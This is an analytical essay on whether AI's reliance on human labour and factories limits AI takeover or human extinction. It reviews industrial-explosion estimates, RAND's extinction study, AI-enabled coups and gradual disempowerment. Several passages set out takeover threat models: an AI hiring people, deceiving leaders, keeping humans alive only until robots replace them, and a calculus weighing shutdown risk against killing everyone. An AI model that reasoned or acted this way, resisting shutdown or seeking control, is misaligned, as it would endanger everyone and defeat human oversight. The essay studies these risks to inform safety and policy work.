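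The only experimental team on the project did not get far enough to test the tool. The team's leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told the physicist that ten months of work on diamond had produced a few poor images of the surface. Without good images, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. His group switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and had more success. He added that nobody had used such tools to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM researchers wrote their company's initials in xenon atoms.

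None of this proves that the machines are impossible, and some defenders have good answers to particular objections. One objection is that the "fingers" of a tiny manipulator would be too bulky to handle individual atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a single finger can bring one to the other, as an experiment with a scanning microscope has shown. If that proved too unreliable, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms for the machine to assemble. These answers address the geometry, but a team would still have to solve practical problems like Moriarty's.

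The physicist guesses that at the current rate of research such factories are at least 60 years away, if they ever come. Yudkowsky's own forecasts have been much too early. In 1999 he guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

But one commenter on the essay pointed out that the current rate of research is the wrong measure if AI does the research. The commenter asked what a million superintelligent systems could do in a few years, and put the chance of something like a very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, though only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. The physicist was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle. So the two largely agreed about physics, but disagreed about how soon superintelligent systems would exist, whether they would cooperate, and how quickly they could do experiments.

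Giving up diamond also has a drawback. Another commenter noted that such stiff materials are attractive mainly because they are supposed to let machines work with atomic precision. Softer machines would be more like living cells, in which each step works only some of the time and other machinery has to repair the failures. They might be no easier to design, and they would lose some of their expected superiority over biology.

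### Can thinking replace the experiments?

The physicist thinks that an AI working in secret would either have to rely on people in a laboratory, and so work at a human pace, or wait for people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take several years. The commenter replied that a million superintelligent systems served by an obedient nation might need only a year or two to get one built. That may be right, but an AI with an obedient nation has already won much of the struggle for power. The physicist similarly argued that an AI could not defeat humanity with technology it could invent only after the defeat.

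Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare an AI waiting for results to a shopper who has a very fast car but still has to spend an hour in the shop. Like Amodei, they think an AI could often cut the number of experiments or the time each one takes. An AI might realise that old data already contained the answer. It could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of a single slow one, or skip the test by building a device that would work under any of its ten best guesses.

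Their historical examples are less favourable than they seem. The Human Genome Project did most of its mapping in the last two years, thanks to better methods, but it still took 13 of its planned 15 years. Their other example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which had to wait until the solar eclipse of 1919 for a test with new observations. They argue that the wait did little to hold back science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But astronomers had been collecting data on the planets for centuries before Einstein used them, and nobody has a comparable record for molecular factories. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that most of what an AI would need to learn is so specific to these machines that unrelated experiments could not supply it. If so, an AI could not easily collect the data under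 cover of ordinary research.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has estimated how difficult it would be for AI to develop particular technologies. It proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are and what equipment they have, and then estimate the time and resources required. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind, on solar power. There is reason to think such work could succeed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. But no rocket reached space for another 41 years, so a sound calculation of what is possible may be little help in predicting when it will happen.

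Until somebody produces such an estimate for molecular machines, there is little support for confident claims that an AI could or could not build them within a year or two. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence could do it, but they call this a guess. They also say that their book does not depend on that guess and that its takeover scenario deliberately leaves out general atomic manufacturing. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the exact technologies in the book's later chapters as speculative. The case for near-term takeover therefore rests mostly on the remote-worker argument.

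### What the case has to establish

The remote-worker argument requires relatively little for a mass-casualty event, because only a handful of people would have to complete the difficult physical steps with an AI's help. If one of them is a terrorist, the AI doesn't have to recruit anybody. The argument does depend on whether AI makes up for the skills such people lack, especially at the laboratory bench, and showing that a model knows the relevant science is not enough to establish that.

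Takeover requires much more than getting one paid stranger to run an errand. Either many people would have to keep doing skilled work for an AI, even after some of them understood what they were working for, or the AI would have to gain enough control of weapons and machinery through computer networks to leave them little choice. Either way, it would have to succeed before its operators shut it down. One successful errand is therefore weak evidence that an AI could take over. It would be much stronger evidence if people obeyed an AI for months against their own interests, or if companies let AI direct essential work without checking it.

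An AI could not rely on human labor after human extinction, so it would have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense to survive, down to mining its own raw materials. Becoming self-sufficient within ten years would require either a very large number of robots or molecular machines that nobody yet knows how to build. If the AI had already taken over, it could order people to build them and would not have to do so in secret.

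## The case that the limit is real but will last only years

Lee and Cotra agree that AI could not survive today without human workers, but Cotra thinks this will probably change within ten years. Her forecast is a judgement, but other researchers have tried to calculate how fast robots and factories could multiply once AI can do the work of the people who now build them.

### What self-sufficiency would take

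In January 2026, Cotra wrote that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems left behind could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. She also wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years.

The AI systems would first need robots to maintain and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them. They would also have to make more copies of themselves. More efficient code would at first let them fit more copies onto the same chips, but once those gains ran out, they would have to expand the whole supply chain, from quartz mines to power stations. To keep growing after that, they would need new sources of energy and materials whenever the old ones ran short. They would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra says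 that AI clearly lacks these abilities today and that some of them would require science far beyond what humans know.

In her debate with Lee, she said she expects this so soon because people are trying to automate physical work and software at the same time, and because she expects AI to become much more intelligent in general. She also suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make existing robot designs useful almost at once, and the question would be how many robots factories could make. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate a yearly doubling in robot production, as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but said that a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would not be worth buying.

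Self-sufficiency also requires companies to use the technology throughout that chain, which Cotra doubts would take more than a couple of years. She argues that AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and do not face the regulation that a business selling to consumers might. They could buy or build up suppliers that were slow to automate. Earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work by then, so replacing them with better ones would be quick.

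These reasons are strongest for AI companies and chip designers, and weaker for mines and electricity grids, which an AI company could not quickly buy or rebuild. Cotra calls the length of the delay an open research problem. If it is two years, AI would need the necessary abilities by early 2034 to pass her ten-year test. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that by March she had written that she underestimated AI capabilities, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. That suggests she is not simply an optimist about software, but it is weak evidence about robots.

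### Directed workers, robot factories and smaller machines

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought describe how physical production might speed up. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI itself and to go more slowly. Companies have much more data on office work than on physical work, and a newly trained AI can run as millions of copies, whereas factories would need years to make millions of even a perfect robot.

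Before robots can do most physical work, AI could direct human workers. It would watch and listen to them through their phones, advise each one, and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

They assume that AI could make the average worker about twice as productive. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies of output within firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They multiply this by three to account for better-run firms, since studies suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They then multiply by two to account for office workers moving into manual jobs after AI has taken over their old ones. The result is twelve, which they round to about ten.

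The figures for workers and firms are based on data about how people and companies differ today, not about the effect of giving the slower ones an AI coach. The doubling of the manual workforce is a guess. Multiplying the factors probably also exaggerates the total. Good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so some of the gain may be counted twice. Twice as many workers in a factory will also not make twice as many goods unless some machines were idle. But even doubling physical output without robots would be a very large change.

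Growth from AI directing people eventually runs out, because people can only work so efficiently. It could continue if robots took over the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a robot industry would then take to double in size.

One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added value worth a little under half of the physical capital it used. If all that value went into new factories and machines, manufacturing capital would double in about two years. The estimate falls to a year or less mainly on the assumption that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

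The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in America earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was as productive as a very good worker might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the factory already exists. New factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry, so the authors lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price. They put less weight on this method.

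The paper gives its conclusion as roughly a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The difference matters a good deal for what could happen by 2036. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

The robot factories might later give way to much smaller machines, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and some duckweeds, tiny floating plants, can double their mass in less than 48 hours, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But nobody knows how to build an industry that works this way. When Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from the falling cost of manufactured goods, their middle estimate of the eventual doubling time is a few hours, and their most aggressive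 is less than a second. The method is clearly unreliable when pushed that far. The case for self-sufficient AI within ten years has to depend on ordinary factories, unless someone solves the problems with molecular machines much sooner than expected.

### An economy that builds its own workers

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed calculation for ordinary factories. Binder is a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He then calculates how fast physical output could grow if AI and robots replaced every worker and no other technology improved.

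His main data are the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity and ore it takes to make a given amount of aluminium. Other government tables show what equipment and buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. In simplified form, the calculation is

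*x = Ax + Dx + gKx*

Here *x* lists what each industry produces in a year. *A* gives the materials and services each industry uses up, *D* what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs for production. The remaining output goes into expansion at the growth rate *g*. Binder leaves out consumption and trade and looks for the largest *g* at which every industry can get what it needs.

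Suppose there is only one industry, in which $100 worth of machines produces another $70 worth of machines each year, after allowing for materials and repairs. If all the new machines are immediately used to make more, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about twelve months.

**The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1** gives the full calculation. It allows for harder mining, a six-month delay for buildings and a one-month delay for equipment. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at the level they could reach in an emergency, or in nine months if they never stop. This assumes the economy reinvests everything. With a more ordinary level of saving, doubling takes about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

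No economy has ever grown nearly this fast, mainly because we reinvest so little. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless today because there would be nobody to work in them, but an economy that could manufacture its own workers would not have this problem.

The result does not depend much on the price of robots. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot body that does the work of about four people, but even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects, output would double in just over two years at the rate factories run today. He also finds similar growth rates in other rich countries. Wassily Leontief, who invented the method Binder uses, projected in 1945 America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting only five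 years ahead, for an economy with the usual human workers.

The assumption that robots can do every job matters much more. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also control a robot, because some remote work already demands spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He thinks existing hardware is nearly good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples are good evidence that some physical jobs don't need anything like a human hand. They are less convincing for the hardest jobs, since an amputee often has another hand and someone has to repair the remote-controlled arm. The hardest jobs matter because cheap robots that can do 95% of factory work would not satisfy the assumption.

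Today's economy also makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start growing at the maximum rate. In **The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2**, Binder models a shift toward machinery that keeps people's consumption at its present level. With factories running at full capacity, the number of robots in the model rises from almost none to about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Electricity and other utilities expand more slowly than most industries. With realistic construction delays and saving, they take four to five years to double, then a little over two years to double again.

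Those years begin when AGI arrives, and Binder says nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. If AGI came at the start of 2030, his model would give about 20 million robots in 2034, but if it came in 2035, there would be few by the end of 2036. His calculation therefore supports the claim that physical dependence could end within several years of AGI, but leaves open whether it will end in the near term. Vasco Grilo similarly thinks the work as a whole shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but not how likely it is (Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*).

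### Ten doublings

A simpler example shows why the doubling time matters so much. Suppose factories have already built a million robots that can do whatever the AI industry needs. Reaching a billion requires ten doublings, which multiply the number of robots by 1,024. If each doubling takes a year, that will take ten years.

Now suppose that makers learn as they go, so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. If the first takes *d* years, ten doublings take

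*T = d × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8)*

which is about four and a half years when *d* is one. A 20% improvement per doubling is close to what Davidson and Hadshar would expect if robots followed the average for the whole economy, where costs halve after about three doublings of production. They have no trustworthy figures for robots and give a range of one to five doublings. At the slow end of that range, the billionth robot arrives after nearly six years, and at the fast end after two.

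| Time for the first doubling | Every doubling takes equally long | Each takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 8.9 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 13.4 years |

Lee's worry about elbow motors matters because durability also affects how fast the number of robots grows. If each robot can help make one new robot a year but half of all robots break beyond repair in that time, the total grows by only 50% a year. Ten doublings would then take about 17 years, assuming no gains from learning.

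The example also depends on its starting and ending numbers. Nobody yet has a million robots of this quality, but a billion may be far more than a self-sufficient AI would need. In the debate with Lee, Cotra spoke of millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Going from one million to ten million takes fewer than three and a half doublings.

### What could slow it down

Growth might slow because some work is much harder to automate than the rest. An economy can keep accelerating if it can reinvest its output to make more of everything it needs, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that the acceleration may stop if even one important input cannot be expanded this way. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the idea to physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that moving and handling objects, which people do without thinking,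 is often harder for machines than mathematics. In the paper's example, AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

The 92-year wait is an example, not a forecast. It follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, the wait would be about 27 years. Still, the example shows how a model can produce rapid progress in software while people keep doing physical work for decades. Jones and Tonetti, two economists, similarly model automation as spreading gradually through the economy, and base their model on the past 70 years of American history. Binder starts his calculation after automation has finished spreading.

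His answer is that a few unautomated tasks would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. He expects that by then AI would have worked out how to automate that task too. This is a good reply about how fast the economy could grow, but it is much less helpful on whether AI could survive human extinction. An economy twenty times the size of ours would still stop if the last 5% of the work were essential and nobody was alive to do it. The workers would also have to be in the right places. As Lee pointed out, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the job that robots cannot do, that person has to be in Chile.

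Chips may be the most serious bottleneck within the industry. A reader of **The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1** argued that more money might not be enough to expand such a complicated sector quickly, perhaps after the first few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that expanding production in the sector could make up for long lead times, though he had not investigated the matter in detail. But a sector's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to copy, and his tables of what a chip factory buys omit its engineers' tacit knowledge.

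Raw materials look like a smaller problem. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its cost would not slow growth much. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains 0.5% now. That share would fall further in a larger economy, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is scarcer. An economy four times the size of today's would largely have exhausted it, according to Binder, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that materials would stop growth, since people have always found substitutes or better ways of mining, though they say the question needs more research.

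Construction and permits take time however cheap labour becomes. **The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3** gives a simple way to see the effect. If machines could grow at a rate *a* without delays, and each new one takes *L* years to come into use, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g = a × e^(−gL)*

With *a* at 0.8 a year, output doubles in 10 months with no delay, 14 months with a half-year delay, and about 22 months with a two-year delay. Delays matter more when the machines are more productive. Ten times the productivity would cut the doubling time to one month with no delay, but only to three and a half months with a half-year delay.

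How long permits would take depends on politics. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, advertises yearly doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". But his fastest estimates, of four to eight months, come from a model that removes all regulatory delays, along with offices and other things that only human workers need. He expects rules to slow the process but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed the robots would become much richer than one that did not. This argument has some merit, since a country that allowed them would be far ahead of an initially equal country that did not after only a few doublings. At first, however, a country would still need advanced chips from the few companies able to make them, so a small number of governments could cause a considerable delay if they agreed to.

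A final objection is that industrial growth depends on people wanting what the factories make. One reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a new car every other day. Another answered that countries might spend without limit on an arms race, or rulers on remaking the world. Binder replies that it would take more than ten times today's physical output for everyone to live like a wealthy American. An economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. Weak demand could slow growth while people are in charge and can decide that they have enough, but an AI expanding its own industry after a takeover would not need customers.

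### Influence before robots

Most of these objections concern how quickly machines could replace workers. They hardly affect the period in which AI directs people, since that requires phones, cameras and software whose advice is worth following. Davidson and Hadshar think this kind of direction could begin before robots are ready and spread quite quickly, although regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace. AI could therefore gain a great deal of influence over industry before industry is automated.

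The same process might also weaken Lee's argument about tacit knowledge. A company that recorded its technicians all day so it could advise them would collect examples of skills that nobody has written down. The recordings would miss some of what a skilled worker feels or notices, but they would be much better training material than a textbook.

The number of people working in factories might even rise for a while. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers at the start of a boom, so that idle factories reopen and hire. AI would then depend on more human labour than before, while increasingly deciding what those people built. This would still be some way from takeover, because workers could ignore the AI's advice and owners could switch it off, at least for as long as they knew how to run the factory without it.

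For this reason, self-sufficiency may be the wrong milestone to watch. Cotra told Lee that it would come quite late, and that weaker versions of the milestone would probably be more useful to policymakers. Policymakers could ask how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AI's instructions.

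## Which catastrophes require an AI that can survive without people

Most of the catastrophes people worry about do not require a self-sufficient AI, which would be hard to achieve. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI could kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad fears among experts, that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon and that they will lose control of it. In either case, an AI could do terrible harm while still depending on people to maintain its power supply.

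Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating evidence for one step towards catastrophe as evidence for the whole path. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the process and why nobody would survive or adapt, even though people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. For permanent loss of control, they have to explain why people could never regain it. The two outcomes also have different physical requirements, which the table compares with those of a mass-casualty event. The table lists extinction twice because an AI could in principle kill everyone and then stop working itself.

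| Outcome | Machine bodies | Human helpers | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | Not needed if people carry out the physical steps | A few, or only the attacker | Not needed |
| Takeover in which people survive | Useful for coercion, though people can supply that too | Very many, for as long as the AI depends on them | Not needed |
| Extinction, after which the AI also fails | Probably needed to reach the last survivors | Many at first, none at the end | Not needed, but the AI may have to outlast its maintainers for a while |
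| Extinction that the AI survives | Needed for every essential physical job | Needed until machines can replace them | Needed |

The least obvious case is one where an AI causes human extinction but does not survive it, because what the AI needs depends on how long the killing takes. If it has to search for survivors, it must keep its chips and power running after its technicians have died, perhaps for months or years. It might do that with spare parts and fuel that people had stockpiled, even if it could not make new chips. That ability would fall far short of self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense.

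### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation tried to work out in detail what it would take for AI to cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The reasoning, Vermeer explains in Scientific American, was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe us out with any tools it might have. The team asked only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI would make one, and they counted an attempt as successful only if it killed every human.

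The team examined how an AI might exploit three dangers that many people already regard as threats to human survival: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The study found nuclear war to be the least plausible route to extinction. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer writes that firing all of them would still probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or make all farmland radioactive, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs. The study considered three ways AI might start such a war: a government might give it a role in launch decisions, or the AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or break into poorly protected systems. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing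 constraints to cause extinction".

The pandemic scenario was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Those numbers are a little too reassuring, because the survivors would be scattered. If the disease struck evenly, a town of 50,000 would have five people left. But some communities would isolate themselves before the disease reached them, and an AI trying to cause extinction would have to find them and kill them in some other way, so it would have to keep operating after most of the people who maintain it were dead. According to passages in The Sociable, the team expects that the infrastructure AI relies on today would almost certainly shut down at that point. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

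Ordinary global warming, even if AI sped it up, would leave some places where people could live. But some gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne, and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

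The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as its objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

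Applied to extinction, the physical limit means that an AI must be able to carry on without people, but RAND's scenarios support this requirement unevenly. It follows directly from the pandemic scenario, where something has to deal with the survivors. The requirement is much less clear in the greenhouse gas scenario. For that one, The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities as the objective of causing extinction, large-scale chemical production and concealment, and doesn't mention surviving without people. Once enough gas was in the air, it would keep heating the planet even if every computer stopped working. The AI's dependence on people would matter earlier, during production, because it would need a great deal of human industry for a long time, and workers, inspectors and atmospheric scientists would have many chances to notice.

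The findings are also less reassuring than the hypothesis. The team ruled out extinction by nuclear war, could not decide about pandemics, and found that the greenhouse gas scenario might disprove the hypothesis. They add that an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody, and that a small surviving population might not withstand the next natural disaster. The study is still good evidence that an AI that could not outlast its maintainers would find it very hard to cause human extinction. The team deliberately excluded disasters that kill billions but leave some people alive, so the study provides no evidence against those.

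### Control before extinction

Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everybody, which conquerors rarely need to do. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI could similarly show its strength and disable the people best able to resist. It might also spread persuasive stories that weakened resistance, or steal money and hire people. It could gain control this way long before it was able to kill everyone, and would then have no need to hurry.

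The Dutch example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but it is a poor model of how an AI would stay in control. The bombing led the Dutch to surrender partly because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in German railwaymen. An AI without robots would have no soldiers or replacement workers unless some people took its side, so its rule would depend even more on obedience than the German occupation did.

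The objection weakens the reassurance people take from RAND's study more than it weakens the study itself. An AI that already ruled would command the physical systems and have much less need to hide, so the takeover would largely meet two of RAND's four requirements. The AI would still need a reason to want extinction and a way to survive without people, however quickly or slowly it killed them. But it could wait to kill them until they had built the machines that would replace them.

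The delay between an AI taking over and no longer needing people still matters over the next ten years. If an AI took over in 2030 and still needed people for another fifteen years, RAND's conclusion about extinction would hold for the whole ten years, but everyone alive in 2036 would be living under the AI. They would have some years to overthrow it while it still needed them.

Existential Risk Observatory also complained that RAND had considered only three methods, when a future AI could use others. That is fair, since three cases cannot rule out others. But almost any slow method would require the AI to outlast its maintainers. An unknown method could avoid this requirement if it killed everyone very quickly or kept working without supervision. It could also replace human industry, as Yudkowsky's molecular machines are supposed to do.

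RAND has studied loss of control separately. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and make systems secure from the design stage. In a RAND exercise, players advised the President after a cyberattack and learned, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and militaries, with no known motive. Such a crisis would not require an AI that could survive human extinction.

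### Whether needing people would hold an AI back

An AI that could not survive without people would have a reason not to kill them, and the more it valued staying in operation, the stronger that reason would be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the standard view that an AI would probably prioritise its own continued operation whatever its final purpose, since it can do little for most purposes once switched off. People usually give this as a reason to fear AI, because such a system might resist shutdown. But as long as AI depends on human labour, it is also a reason to expect that AI would not cause human extinction.

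A rough calculation shows when waiting would pay. Suppose that an AI needs *T* years to become self-sufficient, and that in each of those years there is a chance *h* that people shut it down. If it kills everyone now instead, it has a chance *s* of managing alone. An AI that cared only about surviving would wait as long as

*(1 − h)ᵀ > s*

If an AI had to wait ten years before it could manage without people, and faced a 5% risk of shutdown each year, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving the wait. Killing everyone now would make sense only if it thought its chance of managing alone was higher than that. With a 20% yearly risk, its chance of surviving the wait falls to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that dependence restrains an AI most when people are unlikely to shut it down. An AI that expected its developer to retire it soon would have less to gain by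 waiting. Today, though, waiting would still be the better choice, because the AI would have almost no chance of managing alone.

The calculation leaves out the option of taking control, which could reduce an AI's risk of being shut down without losing its workforce. An AI that depends on people therefore has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. The more it needs them, the more it stands to gain from making sure they cannot refuse to work.

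An AI that depends on human industry would not necessarily need all eight billion people. It might need only the workers who maintain its chips, power and transport, and the farmers, doctors and many others who support those workers, though that could still be a very large population.

A more hopeful argument is based on mutualism, the biological term for a relationship in which two species benefit from each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, which the wolves could easily kill. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Mutualism can last even when one species is far more powerful than the other. People could probably wipe out bees, but we protect them because they pollinate our crops.

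According to this argument, powerful agents with conflicting goals usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Fighting to the end uses a lot of resources, and even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage when desperate. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to exterminate us, but also easier to cooperate with us or stay out of our way. On this view, there is no general reason to expect a more capable AI to be more likely to choose extermination.

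Dependence on human labour strengthens this argument, because it gives an AI an obvious reason to cooperate with people. But beekeepers depend on their bees' labour and still decide where the hives stand and how much honey to take. The argument accepts that an AI could domesticate people, and holds that this need not be a catastrophe, since many domestic cats live more comfortably than wild ones. Domesticated people might indeed be comfortable, but they would have lost control if they lived well only because an AI allowed it, so domestication would be a form of takeover.

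Mutualism also lasts only as long as both sides have something to offer. Farmers kept millions of horses until tractors could do the work, and then kept far fewer. If robots made human labour unnecessary, our safety would depend on the AI wishing us well or having no use for anything we need. Indifference would not protect us much, as people have destroyed many rainforest species without wishing to harm them. We do leave many other species alone, but this is weak evidence that an AI would leave us alone, because the people who run its power stations could turn it off, and those species pose no similar threat to us.

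Depending on people would not restrain an AI that does not care about its own survival. A system following a terrorist's instructions might help with an attack that eventually shut down its own data centre. A misaligned AI might have a goal that it could achieve before the power failed, or it might overestimate how long it could last. The usual claim is only that AIs tend to preserve themselves, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the strength of this tendency depends on the system and the constraints on it. An AI of this kind could cause a mass-casualty event, but extinction would be harder to cause because the AI might stop working while there were still survivors.

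### Coups by people who use AI

A misaligned AI has to find people who will act for it, but a president or general already has such people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the risk that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

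The summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that rulers also depend on people: even today's dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and cyber offence could make many of these people unnecessary. The leaders of an institution might make its AI workforce loyal to them alone. Somebody might build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people then rely on. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to capabilities nobody else could match.

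The physical requirements depend on the kind of coup. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, describes three kinds. An elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, which might take very little machinery if the police and officials kept following orders. Plotters could subvert an existing army and use its weapons. Or a private group could build an AI-controlled force. The private group would face most of the obstacles in Lee's robot factory story, such as permits, suppliers and workers who talk, while a president or general would already have buildings, weapons and staff.

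The shortage of robots offers some protection against coups. Software might replace a ministry's analysts, but it cannot guard a parliament or arrest a judge. Until machines can do those jobs, plotters will need people who might refuse, so how long the protection lasts depends on how quickly armies and police forces adopt drones and robots. But people often obey orders that look lawful, and plotters may need them to obey only until resistance seems pointless.

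A successful coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the *AI-enabled coups* summary, a reader argues that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. It would take over a working state whose army and workforce were used to taking orders, so it would have little need to recruit anyone. The reader also notes that if the AI did hand power to the plotters as instructed, this would be some evidence that its developers had aligned it.

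### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without anybody seizing it. In gradual disempowerment, people and institutions leave more and more decisions to AI until they have little influence over what happens. Workers, managers and officials keep doing their jobs throughout, so the AI has people to do the physical work.

Moon, the mathematician on RAND's extinction study, has modelled this process with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes several ways a group can lose control of its own decisions. Automation can remove people from a decision. AI systems can in effect become members of the group that decides. They can also control the agenda by shaping which options people see. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest danger, because people don't notice that an option is missing if they never knew about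 it.

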